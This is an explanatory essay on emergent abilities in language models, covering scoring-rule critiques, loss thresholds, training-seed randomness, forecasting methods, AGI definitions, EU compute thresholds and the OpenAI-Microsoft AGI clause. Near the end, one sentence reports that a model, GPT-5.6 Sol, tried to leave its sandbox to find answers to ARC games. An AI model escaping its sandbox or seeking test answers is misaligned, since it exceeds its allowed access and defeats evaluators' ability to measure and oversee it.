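Wei and colleagues plotted test scores against the computation used in training or the number of parameters. For an emergent ability, the scores stay close to random guessing until the models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. Most of their examples used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model gets no further training.

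One example was Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands what words mean. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design. Some prompting techniques showed the same pattern, such as asking a model to write out its intermediate steps, which began to help only at about 100 billion parameters.

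The most-cited case is three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80% (Ganguli et al., 2022, cited in Berti et al.).

Three models are very few for judging whether an ability appears suddenly. The largest has more than 13 times as many parameters as the next, and we can't tell from these figures whether accuracy jumped somewhere in that gap or rose steadily across it. It is also unclear at what point a model counts as having the ability. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, but in these figures accuracy rises most beyond that size.

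Wei and colleagues did not think the threshold for an ability was fixed, and expected better training data to lower it. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues found support for this in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*. They trained 36 models, with between 1 million and 165 million parameters, on simplified text. The simpler text improved the models' ability to do tasks without examples or task-specific training, an ability researchers had mainly seen in models with billions of parameters.

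### How the scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has *L* digits and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If mistakes in different digits are independent, then:

$$\text{chance that the whole answer is right} = p^{L} \qquad\qquad \text{average number of wrong digits} = L(1-p)$$

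With five digits, steady progress on each digit gives these results:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

A researcher who counts only perfect answers would see a jump from 3% to 59%, even though the number of wrong digits from the same models falls steadily, by half a digit at each step.

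Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric can make an ability look emergent. They had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers in two ways. Accuracy jumped as model size increased, but the number of token changes needed to correct each answer fell smoothly.

They also gave the models more questions, because a short test can miss a weak ability. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

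The pattern extended beyond arithmetic. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the right option highest. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough rule.

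The three-digit addition figures fit this explanation quite well. If we treat the answers as having four digits, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% imply that the models got about 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right. Between the second and third models, whole-answer accuracy rose three times as much per tenfold increase in size as it did between the first and second, while the implied accuracy per digit rose only a little over half as much. The per-digit figures are calculated from the formula, not measured, but they show that the whole-answer results don't require a sudden change in the models.

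### Replies to the metric objection

Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to choose an answer. That reason is weak, because multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. Their stronger point was that a smoother measure did not let them predict when accuracy would start to rise sharply.

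Berti and colleagues object to measuring arithmetic by counting changed tokens. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 has one wrong digit but is off by 7,000, so a model could score well by writing plausible digits without adding properly. They also list a few tasks on which scores jumped even with partial credit, including French-to-English translation.

They also think Schaeffer and colleagues set the threshold for a jump too high. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for values above 100 on a measure that divides the difference between the best and worst scores by the typical step from one model to the next. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would give a value of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

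CSET points out that partial credit may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a model that can almost do a task is often little more useful than one that can't do it at all. This doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who claim only that smooth measures make the useful ability easier to predict.

But they found their smooth measures after the jumps had happened. For a complicated task, nobody may know beforehand which measure will be smooth. CSET gives the example of a RAND experiment in which teams, some with access to a language model, spent hundreds of hours on plans for biological attacks. It is hard to think of a simple partial score that would have shown when a model would start to help. The US House science committee therefore went too far when it wrote that rigorous statistics had "debunked" the work of Wei and colleagues.

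### Thresholds in training loss

Two models of the same size can differ greatly in ability if one was trained on more text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares models by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 2.2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 11%.

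They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues describe such an ability with a threshold η:

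$$\text{performance above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *L* is the training loss, and *f* increases as the loss falls.

The threshold remained when they replaced accuracy on the exam questions with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the right option and the Brier score. The Brier score measures the error in all the probabilities, so lower is better. It fell before the threshold, but only to 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a 25% chance. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning anything about the right ones. This matters because Schaeffer and colleagues had used a smooth Brier score as evidence that the jumps of another model family, LaMDA, were not real.

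Du and colleagues give good evidence that some abilities start to appear at a point that can't be predicted from earlier results. Their evidence for a sudden leap is weaker, because performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below the threshold. The 2.2 threshold also applies only to their data, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens.

Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues that offers a reason for such thresholds. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, models learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues argue that a model has limited capacity and gains more by using it on common patterns in web text, until the model is large enough, or the biographies common enough, for the facts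 to be worth learning. The jumps in learning also appeared in the models' loss, so a strict scoring rule could not have caused them.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Loss does not always predict ability. Berti and colleagues report an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues trained Llama 2 further, one version on Basque alone and another on Basque mixed with 20% English. Both became equally good at predicting Basque text, but the version with English suddenly gained eight points on multiple-choice tests, while the other never had such a jump. The Basque-only version had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt (in-context learning).

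*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed that in-context learning accounts for most emergent abilities. According to Berti and colleagues, the study tested four model families on 22 tasks and separated the effects of examples in the prompt from those of instruction tuning, which is training to follow instructions. Without examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model could have memorised, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. A TU Darmstadt notice about the research, *LLMs*, presents these results as evidence against the emergence of dangerous complex thinking.

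This is a useful warning against counting every new test score as a separate emergent ability. But it doesn't explain in-context learning, which nobody explicitly trained the early models to do either. Berti and colleagues question whether the results still matter, given how well later models reason. High scores alone can't settle this, because developers have trained the later models on instructions and reasoning problems, so their abilities may not be emergent in the sense of being untrained.

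The training text provides more direct evidence. In another study that Berti and colleagues review, researchers compared the outputs of the Pythia models, whose training data is public, with how often related phrases occurred in that data. On trivia questions, the larger models' outputs matched those frequencies more closely, which suggests memorisation. On translation and mathematical word problems, the link weakened as the models got larger. Running this check on a commercial model requires access to its training data.

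### Differences between training runs

Researchers usually train only one model of each size. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and a different seed can produce a model with different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested how much the seed matters by training small models to add long numbers, with 200 seeds for each size. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers.

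At many sizes, some models added the longer numbers well, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could still see a sudden jump if one model failed and the next larger one succeeded. With other random seeds, the results rose almost in a straight line.

Training only one model of each size can make a steady rise in the chance of learning a skill look like a sharp threshold. Suppose models of four increasing sizes have a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of learning a skill, and a researcher trains one of each. In 54% of such experiments, every model up to some size would fail and every larger one would succeed.

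Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, and still found the two groups, so the scoring rule did not cause them. Models did need a minimum size. Those with one layer never learned to handle the longer numbers, however wide they were. But the minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in language models. They replaced the upper layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, with random numbers and trained the model further, using 80 seeds. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training text, some of the models stayed near zero on MMLU, a large exam benchmark, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large reached that level every time. Much of this difference came from whether the models had learned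 to answer in the multiple-choice format, so it is weak evidence about deeper skills. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model to see whether the same thing happens.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests that the randomness comes from when a model learns which earlier words to use for a task. It examined five sizes of Pythia model, with ten seeds each, at many points during training. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned such a pattern, and the timing differed between seeds. A model makes little progress before it learns the pattern and improves quickly afterwards.

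### Reasoning models, agents and the state of the dispute

Berti and colleagues report that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 83.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 13.4% for GPT-4o. This large gain is not an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense, because o1 also differed from GPT-4o in its training and in how long it reasoned before answering. Testing for emergence in that sense would require comparing reasoning models that differ only in size.

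It is also hard to say whether anyone trained the habits of reasoning models directly. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues rewarded several models for correct answers and for longer responses with explicit steps. The models began to check their work and abandon bad approaches. The experiment did not reward those habits specifically, but rewarding correct answers alone rarely produced them.

The scoring rule matters even more for agents. If an agent independently passed each of the 27 checkpoints in an average OSWorld 2.0 workflow, raising its reliability at each checkpoint from 90% to 97% would raise the share of workflows it finished from 6% to 44%. Real checkpoints are not independent, but a modest improvement in reliability could still cause a sudden rise in the binary completion rate.

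Groups of agents can also have properties that no single agent has, which is closer to what complexity scientists study. Berti and colleagues describe a game in which up to 200 agents, meeting in pairs, settled on a shared name without central control. Committed agents could then overturn the choice, but the share of the group required ranged from about 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

Researchers still disagree about how suddenly abilities emerge (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Sun and Wang, in work that Berti and colleagues review, found no sharp jumps on 12 benchmarks when they analysed thousands of publicly available models together. But pooling models could smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes in different families. Controlled experiments provide better evidence. They show that strict scoring can produce a jump by itself, which probably explains many of the famous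 examples, but also that some abilities start abruptly even when researchers measure them on a continuous scale.

### Predicting a jump

Wei and colleagues defined emergence partly by unpredictability, so an ability can stop counting as emergent once a better forecasting method can predict it. The simplest method is to measure very low success rates. Hu and colleagues did this by having models try each problem until they solved it, which can reveal progress long before an ordinary test does. They used this only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters.

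Snell and colleagues instead fine-tuned small models, giving them extra training on the task being studied. A fine-tuned model performs above chance at a smaller size than an ordinary one, and more fine-tuning data lowers that size further. By fitting a curve to this shift, they estimated the size at which models would gain the ability without fine-tuning. According to Berti and colleagues, the method works only up to about four times the scale of the models already tested. It could therefore give some warning about the next model in a series, but not about one a hundred times larger.

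A newer method helps small models during the test. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of a worked solution, either by showing its beginning or by hiding some of its words. A third method let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. Even models that scored close to zero without help got some questions right with enough of it, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints increased. The researchers then fitted a single curve to size and hints together:

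$$\text{accuracy} = \max\!\left(F,\; L + \frac{A-L}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)}}\right)$$

*C* is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, and *H* is the amount of help. *F* is the score of models that can't yet do the task. *L* and *A* set the bottom and top of the curve, and the β values set its slope and position. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for a model without hints.

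van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation of the largest one. The forecast for the largest model was within 3 percentage points of its actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks they reported, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

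These are much better forecasts, and they suggest small models make measurable progress while their ordinary scores are still near zero. But the larger models already existed, and the researchers chose the shape of the curve after seeing how whole model families behaved. Predicting the scores of a model nobody has trained yet would be a harder test. The method also needs correct worked solutions or a stronger model, and both may be missing for the abilities people most want to predict, such as making a new scientific discovery.

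### How to test a claim of emergence

Anyone testing whether an ability appears suddenly with size can avoid most of these problems by planning the whole experiment beforehand:

1. **Define the ability.** The testers should decide what score counts as having it, and how large a departure from the earlier trend would count as a jump.
2. **Use enough sizes.** The models should have the same design, training text and prompts. Three sizes are too few, and the testers should add more around any apparent jump.
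3. **Score the same answers in several ways.** These should include an all-or-nothing score, partial credit, and the probability of the right answer, each compared with guessing. To have a 95% chance of catching a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the testers need about 3,000 attempts.
4. **Repeat the training.** Each size near the jump needs several seeds, and the testers should publish every result, not just the average. Even ten runs can miss an ability. If each run has a 20% chance of success, all ten will fail about 11% of the time.
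5. **Make a prediction first.** The testers should publish a forecast from the smaller models before they test the larger one. If it is accurate, the ability was predictable, however steep the curve. If it fails, a better method might still have worked, so they should try more than one.

Testers should separately check any claim that nobody trained the model for the ability. They should search the training data for the task and close imitations of it, and test the model before instruction tuning, with and without examples in the prompt.

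Outsiders can show that a commercial model has an ability, but they usually can't show that the ability appeared suddenly or that nobody trained the model to have it, because they have neither the training data nor a series of smaller versions of the model. Repeating the training of a leading model would be too expensive even for most developers. But a developer could publish a dated forecast of its next model's abilities before training it, which would cost very little compared with the training.

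## Whether emergence helps to classify a system

People who argue about AGI use emergence in three ways. Some treat it as a criterion, counting a system as AGI because its abilities are emergent. Others treat it as evidence that a system generalises, meaning that it succeeds at things it has not practised. Still others treat it as a warning that nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. Emergence is a poor criterion because very narrow systems can meet it, but the other two uses are often reasonable.

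### The argument from untrained abilities

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the language models of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer built in 1945. Today's computers are far faster and more reliable, but people still recognise ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They expect that people will similarly recognise ChatGPT and its contemporaries as the first AGI systems.

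Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call a system narrow if it does only the tasks its engineers planned for. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections. Training one model on many chosen tasks doesn't make it general in their view, because the engineers still chose them. Language models can do tasks that nobody chose. Some could translate between two languages although their training data contained no translations from one to the other. A user can also invent a task, such as finding "equiantonyms", which are opposites with the same number of letters, like "fast" and "slow". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig therefore consider in-context learning especially important, because it extends a model's range from tasks in the training text to anything a user can describe.

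The novelist Robin Sloan made a similar case in January 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sloan wrote that earlier landmarks such as AlphaGo each had a particular purpose, while training language models produced abilities far beyond those of the earlier systems.

None of this requires abilities to appear suddenly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that strict scoring produced the well-known jump in arithmetic scores, and they think general intelligence grows continuously.

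Their argument is a good answer to anyone who regards a language model as a bundle of narrow programs, but it shows only that the model's abilities are broad. They admit that the models of 2023 made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases, so a definition that also requires competence still has to set a minimum level of performance.

"Untrained" can also mean either that the developers did not intend to teach an ability or that the training data contained nothing like it. A model that predicts internet text is trained on many examples of legal argument, even if its developers did not intend to teach that skill. An ability is strong evidence of generalisation only if the training data contained nothing similar.

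### Why almost every neural network would qualify

Havlík thinks the abilities of language models are emergent in the same way as those of other complex systems. An artificial neuron only adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Yet nobody can work out from these rules which abilities a network of billions of neurons will have, so developers have to train the network to find out.

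The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property "weakly emergent" if the only way to derive it is to run the system or a simulation of it. His examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. Havlík suggests something similar applies to neural networks, which are also extremely sensitive to their starting point. In one experiment, changing a single starting weight by about 0.0000000001 could affect the result as much as replacing every weight with a random number.

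Havlík gives a good reason for rejecting definitions of emergence based on size. If developers had built only very large models, nobody could have compared them with small ones, but the large models' abilities would have arisen in the same way. He also disputes the claim that in-context learning explains away emergent abilities, because examples in a prompt are just part of the input, which the whole network processes. He is right that learning from the examples is an ability of the model, but testers still need to find out how well the model performs without them.

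This kind of emergence would exclude almost nothing as a criterion for AGI, and Havlík does not propose it as one. One of his examples is a network that can identify cats in pictures it has never seen. The ability belongs to the whole network, not to any single neuron. That makes it emergent by his account, but a program that only recognises cats isn't AGI by any definition.

His discussion of "grokking" is more useful as evidence of generalisation. In 2022, OpenAI researchers found that a small network could memorise its training examples and still do no better than chance on new ones. When they kept training it on the same examples, its accuracy on new ones sometimes rose suddenly towards 100% long afterwards. The network had learned a general rule, which may or may not have replaced the memorised answers. The evidence for this was the score on new examples, which would have been just as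 informative if it had risen slowly.

### Looking for reorganisation inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues look for evidence that a network has formed simpler internal representations that account for its success, and would not accept test scores alone as evidence of emergence. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone uses the word "emergence". The table pairs each condition with one of the more closely related findings about neural networks. Most of these findings come from their review.

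| Condition | What it requires | A finding that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description | A language model's errors fell sharply as it formed an internal structure for syntax |
| Criticality | The system changes rapidly to a new organisation, as water does when it freezes | The statistical pattern of a network's weights changed just as its test error peaked |
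| Compression | The system builds a compact internal model and uses it to do better | A network trained on moves in the board game Othello formed a representation of the board |
| Novel bases | The system finds a few building blocks that it can combine to describe much more | Some parts of language models represent abstract variables, as in the ABA patterns |
| Generalisation | Abilities gained on one task help with different tasks | Language models continued series of measurements from changing physical systems without extra training |

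Krakauer and colleagues ask for internal evidence because they distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence. Quartz is an example of knowledge-out emergence. Its atoms follow simple rules, and when enough of them bond under high pressure, the crystal becomes piezoelectric, so squeezing it produces a voltage. Nobody designed the atoms to do this. Brains, economies and language models are knowledge-in systems, which absorb a lot of structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every weight in a language model to fit human text, so a new ability may have been copied from the text piece by piece.

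A sudden improvement doesn't show that a capability is emergent either. A computer program may fail completely until a programmer writes the last loop and then work perfectly, but we wouldn't normally call the result emergent.

OthelloGPT shows how hard it is to interpret evidence from inside a network. Researchers trained it only on sequences of legal Othello moves, with no description of the board. They found that its internal activity represented the state of the board, which would be a compact way to work out which moves are legal. A later study argued that this supposed model of the board was a large "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues also think there is only weak evidence that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves, and they leave open whether OthelloGPT is a case of emergence.

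Krakauer and colleagues offer a sensible definition of emergence, but it doesn't separate narrow systems from general ones. If better experiments showed that OthelloGPT met the definition, it would have met a stricter standard than most language models have, although it can only continue games of Othello. A system could also do every office job using an enormous collection of heuristics and still fail the standard.

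### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues address generality in the last part of their argument, where they distinguish emergent capability, meaning skill at a task, from emergent intelligence, meaning the use of compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, but it can't adapt its methods to a new purpose. A physicist who understands the inverse-square law for gravity can use the same idea for light, sound and electric charge. They summarise this kind of intelligence as "less is more", and in September 2025 they considered it unproven in language models.

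Krakauer and colleagues take one example from research on how people and monkeys learn which symbols belong together. Both can learn through long trial and error, and they develop a similar pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. People can also develop the pattern within minutes if someone explains the task. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated this effect of instruction in a language model.

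Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could correctly reply that language models routinely follow new instructions. But this describes the models' behaviour, and Krakauer and colleagues are asking whether an instruction reorganises the network's internal activity in a similar way. Researchers could investigate this by recording a model's activity before and after it reads an explanation of a task, then comparing it with the activity of a model that learned the same task from thousands of examples.

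For classifying a system, "emergent intelligence" adds little to the definitions based on learning. It mainly consists of quick learning, low energy use and the transfer of ideas to new problems, which testers can measure without deciding what is emergent. A system can also do well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, GPT-6 Astra learned most ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median player, but at a far higher cost.

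### If only performance counts

Most definitions of AGI judge what a system can do, not how it came to do it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig defend this principle by separating two kinds of criticism. An empirical critic predicts that a method will not work, and is wrong if a system built that way passes a good test. A prescriptive critic says that even a system that passes must also be built in a particular way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, people should improve it. According to an interview introduction from the Poggio Lab at MIT, Agüera y Arcas has since gone further, arguing that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of, and that language models really are intelligent.

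A machine that could do everything a human can should count as AGI even if its developers foresaw each ability and trained it deliberately. Schools teach people to read and do algebra, and nobody discounts those skills because a teacher planned the lessons.

How a model acquired an ability still matters when testers can try only a sample of tasks, because the model may have trained narrowly on the types of question in the sample. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make this point about professional exams.

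Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of the kinds of task it has practised and 40% of the others. If practised kinds make up 90% of the test but only half of the job, its results will be:

$$\text{test score} = 0.9(95\%) + 0.1(40\%) = 89.5\%$$

$$\text{success at the job} = 0.5(95\%) + 0.5(40\%) = 67.5\%$$

An employer who saw only the test score would expect the system to fail about one task in ten, but it would fail about one in three. The employer could avoid this mistake by finding out what the system had practised, or by testing it on tasks drawn at random from the job. With the random test, the employer would not need to know how the system had trained. Evidence that an ability is untrained is therefore most valuable when the test is narrow and the claim is broad, as is nearly always the case with AGI.

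### Whether tool use and computer control are emergent

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig included "calling out to other services to take actions" among the tasks that models could do without explicit training on each one. That description is out of date. Developers now train models in two main stages: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the second stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Agents do much of their work on a computer by writing code, so some of their most useful skills for the job are clearly trained.

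The timing also suggests that training after pretraining was important. Agents improved greatly from 2023 to late 2025, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining loss. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

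OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, puts more emphasis on pretraining, writing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers' methods mostly "harness" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Both accounts can be partly right. A model has to learn the exact format for calling a search engine, but its ability to choose search terms may come from pretraining.

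Computer control probably also comes from a mixture of direct training and transfer. XLANG Lab attributed much of the success of the leading agents in 2025 to large amounts of computer-use data. But when Anthropic introduced the ability in October 2024, it said that it had trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to others. Claude had presumably read a great deal about those other programs, so this was good evidence of transfer but not of an ability that arose without relevant training data.

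To measure how far the training carries over, a developer could test the same model before and after it, on familiar software and on new software. If *F* is the score on familiar software and *N* the score on new software, then:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}}}{F_{\text{after}}-F_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose the model scores 5% on both familiar and new programs before training. Afterwards it scores 75% on the familiar programs and 40% on the new ones. The transfer is 35/70, or 50%, so half of the improvement carried over to the new programs. If the model had only memorised where the buttons are, the transfer would be close to zero. The two sets of tasks should be about equally hard for people, because otherwise the ratio would partly reflect the difference in difficulty.

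The strength of the evidence also depends on how new the software is. A different spreadsheet program has the same rows, columns and formulas as familiar ones, so success with it shows only modest transfer. Success with software written for the test would be stronger evidence. The same applies to tools. Calling another search engine is routine, but an agent that combined several tools invented for the test, after reading what each one did, would be using them in a way it had not been trained to.

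Astra came close to this when it wrote programs to predict how patrols would move in an ARC-AGI-3 game. OpenAI had certainly trained it to write code, but nobody had told it the rules of the game. How much of this counts as untrained transfer depends on whether its training included similar games.

Krakauer and colleagues would want more than a high transfer score, presumably a single internal representation of, say, saving a file that the model used in both a word processor and an image editor. Such a finding would help explain the transfer and predict where it would fail. But an employer who wants to know whether the agent can use the company's accounting system would learn more by testing the agent on that system.

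### Emergence as a warning

Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers can forecast some benchmark scores, but they can't tell from a predicted fall in loss whether a model will be able to run a company's accounts or break into its network. Kaplan considers loss a good guide to a model's overall strength after pretraining, which is a less detailed prediction than saying which abilities it will have.

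Even the trend in loss can change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, which is about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement, which used a small set of text from OpenAI's own code, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

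Such a warning applies to both narrow and general systems, and doesn't count for or against calling a system AGI. It is a reason to test each new model for abilities and behaviour that nobody planned. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to leave its sandbox to look for answers to the ARC games, and testers learned of this because someone had examined the sessions as well as the scores.

### The general-purpose category in European law

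According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, but general-purpose models by their capabilities. The European Commission's 2021 proposal was based on levels of risk, and the Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The risks of a program that sorts job applications are easier to assess than those of a model that people will use for many purposes its developer never listed.

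The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition applies whether the developer trained the model for those tasks or the abilities appeared suddenly. The category is much broader than AGI, since it includes ordinary language models. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the category may even cover models that a company never releases.

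Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

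A compute threshold is a reasonable response to abilities that nobody can predict, because a developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts, when there is no model to test. But the threshold works only if the amount of compute remains a good guide to what a model can do.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute threshold

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines such progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It can be written as a multiplier:

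$$C_{\text{effective}} = m \times C$$

*C* is the number of operations actually used, and *m* is how many times more efficient the new methods are than the old ones. A legal threshold limits *C*, while a model's abilities depend on $C_{\text{effective}}$.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated the gains by training small models with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, *m* is about 44. A capability that once required 10<sup>25</sup> operations would then require about 2.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, far below the threshold.

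That figure is only an illustration, because Patel and Han used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations and fairly easy tests. The gains may be larger in big models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little at a small scale and much more at a large one. In his invented example, the same change makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 4 times more efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>.

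Anthropic also revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that many took far fewer. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this in a statement reported by 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models might soon need less compute than anyone monitors. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models may not include the strongest ones, and that the danger depends on how much compute the worrying abilities require.

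The disclosure doesn't show that any Claude model falls outside the European rules. Anthropic's figure is ten times the Act's threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fit Anthropic's description and still be covered by the Act. The difficulty will grow as developers learn to produce the same abilities with less compute. The Act partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to change the threshold in response to better algorithms, and to designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities.

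Pachocki proposes using pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Loss reflects the result of pretraining, so developers could not get around a limit on loss by using a more efficient method, as they can with a limit on compute. But companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their loss figures hard to compare, and loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. A limit that allowed GPT-4 would probably have allowed GPT-5.2 as well, even though their capabilities differ greatly.

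Regulators could reduce these problems by using compute and loss only to decide which models to test, and basing the stricter duties on the test results. They could then test any model that used more than a fairly small amount of compute, or whose loss fell below a fairly high level. Developers might face some unnecessary testing, but thresholds that covered too few models could leave a dangerous one untested.

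## Who declares AGI and what depends on it

The European Union has defined a category of general-purpose models and attached legal duties to it. OpenAI and Microsoft made commercial rights depend on whether AGI had been reached. AGI has no agreed definition, and for several years only OpenAI could declare that it had arrived.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power but did not want to become an ordinary product company, so it decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause's wording through OpenAI's announcements and points out that such a contract needs something more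 concrete than the Charter's definition of AGI.

The companies reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. According to documents seen by The Information, a technology news site, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that this was in addition to a requirement much like the Charter's. When the test was reported in December 2024, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

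The profit test made sense as a contract term, because the investors' rights would end only when the technology could earn enough to pay them in full. It was a poor test of intelligence, since a narrow product that sold well enough could meet it. It was also less exact than it looks, because the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits. Judging that ability requires a forecast, and two honest forecasters could differ by tens of billions of dollars.

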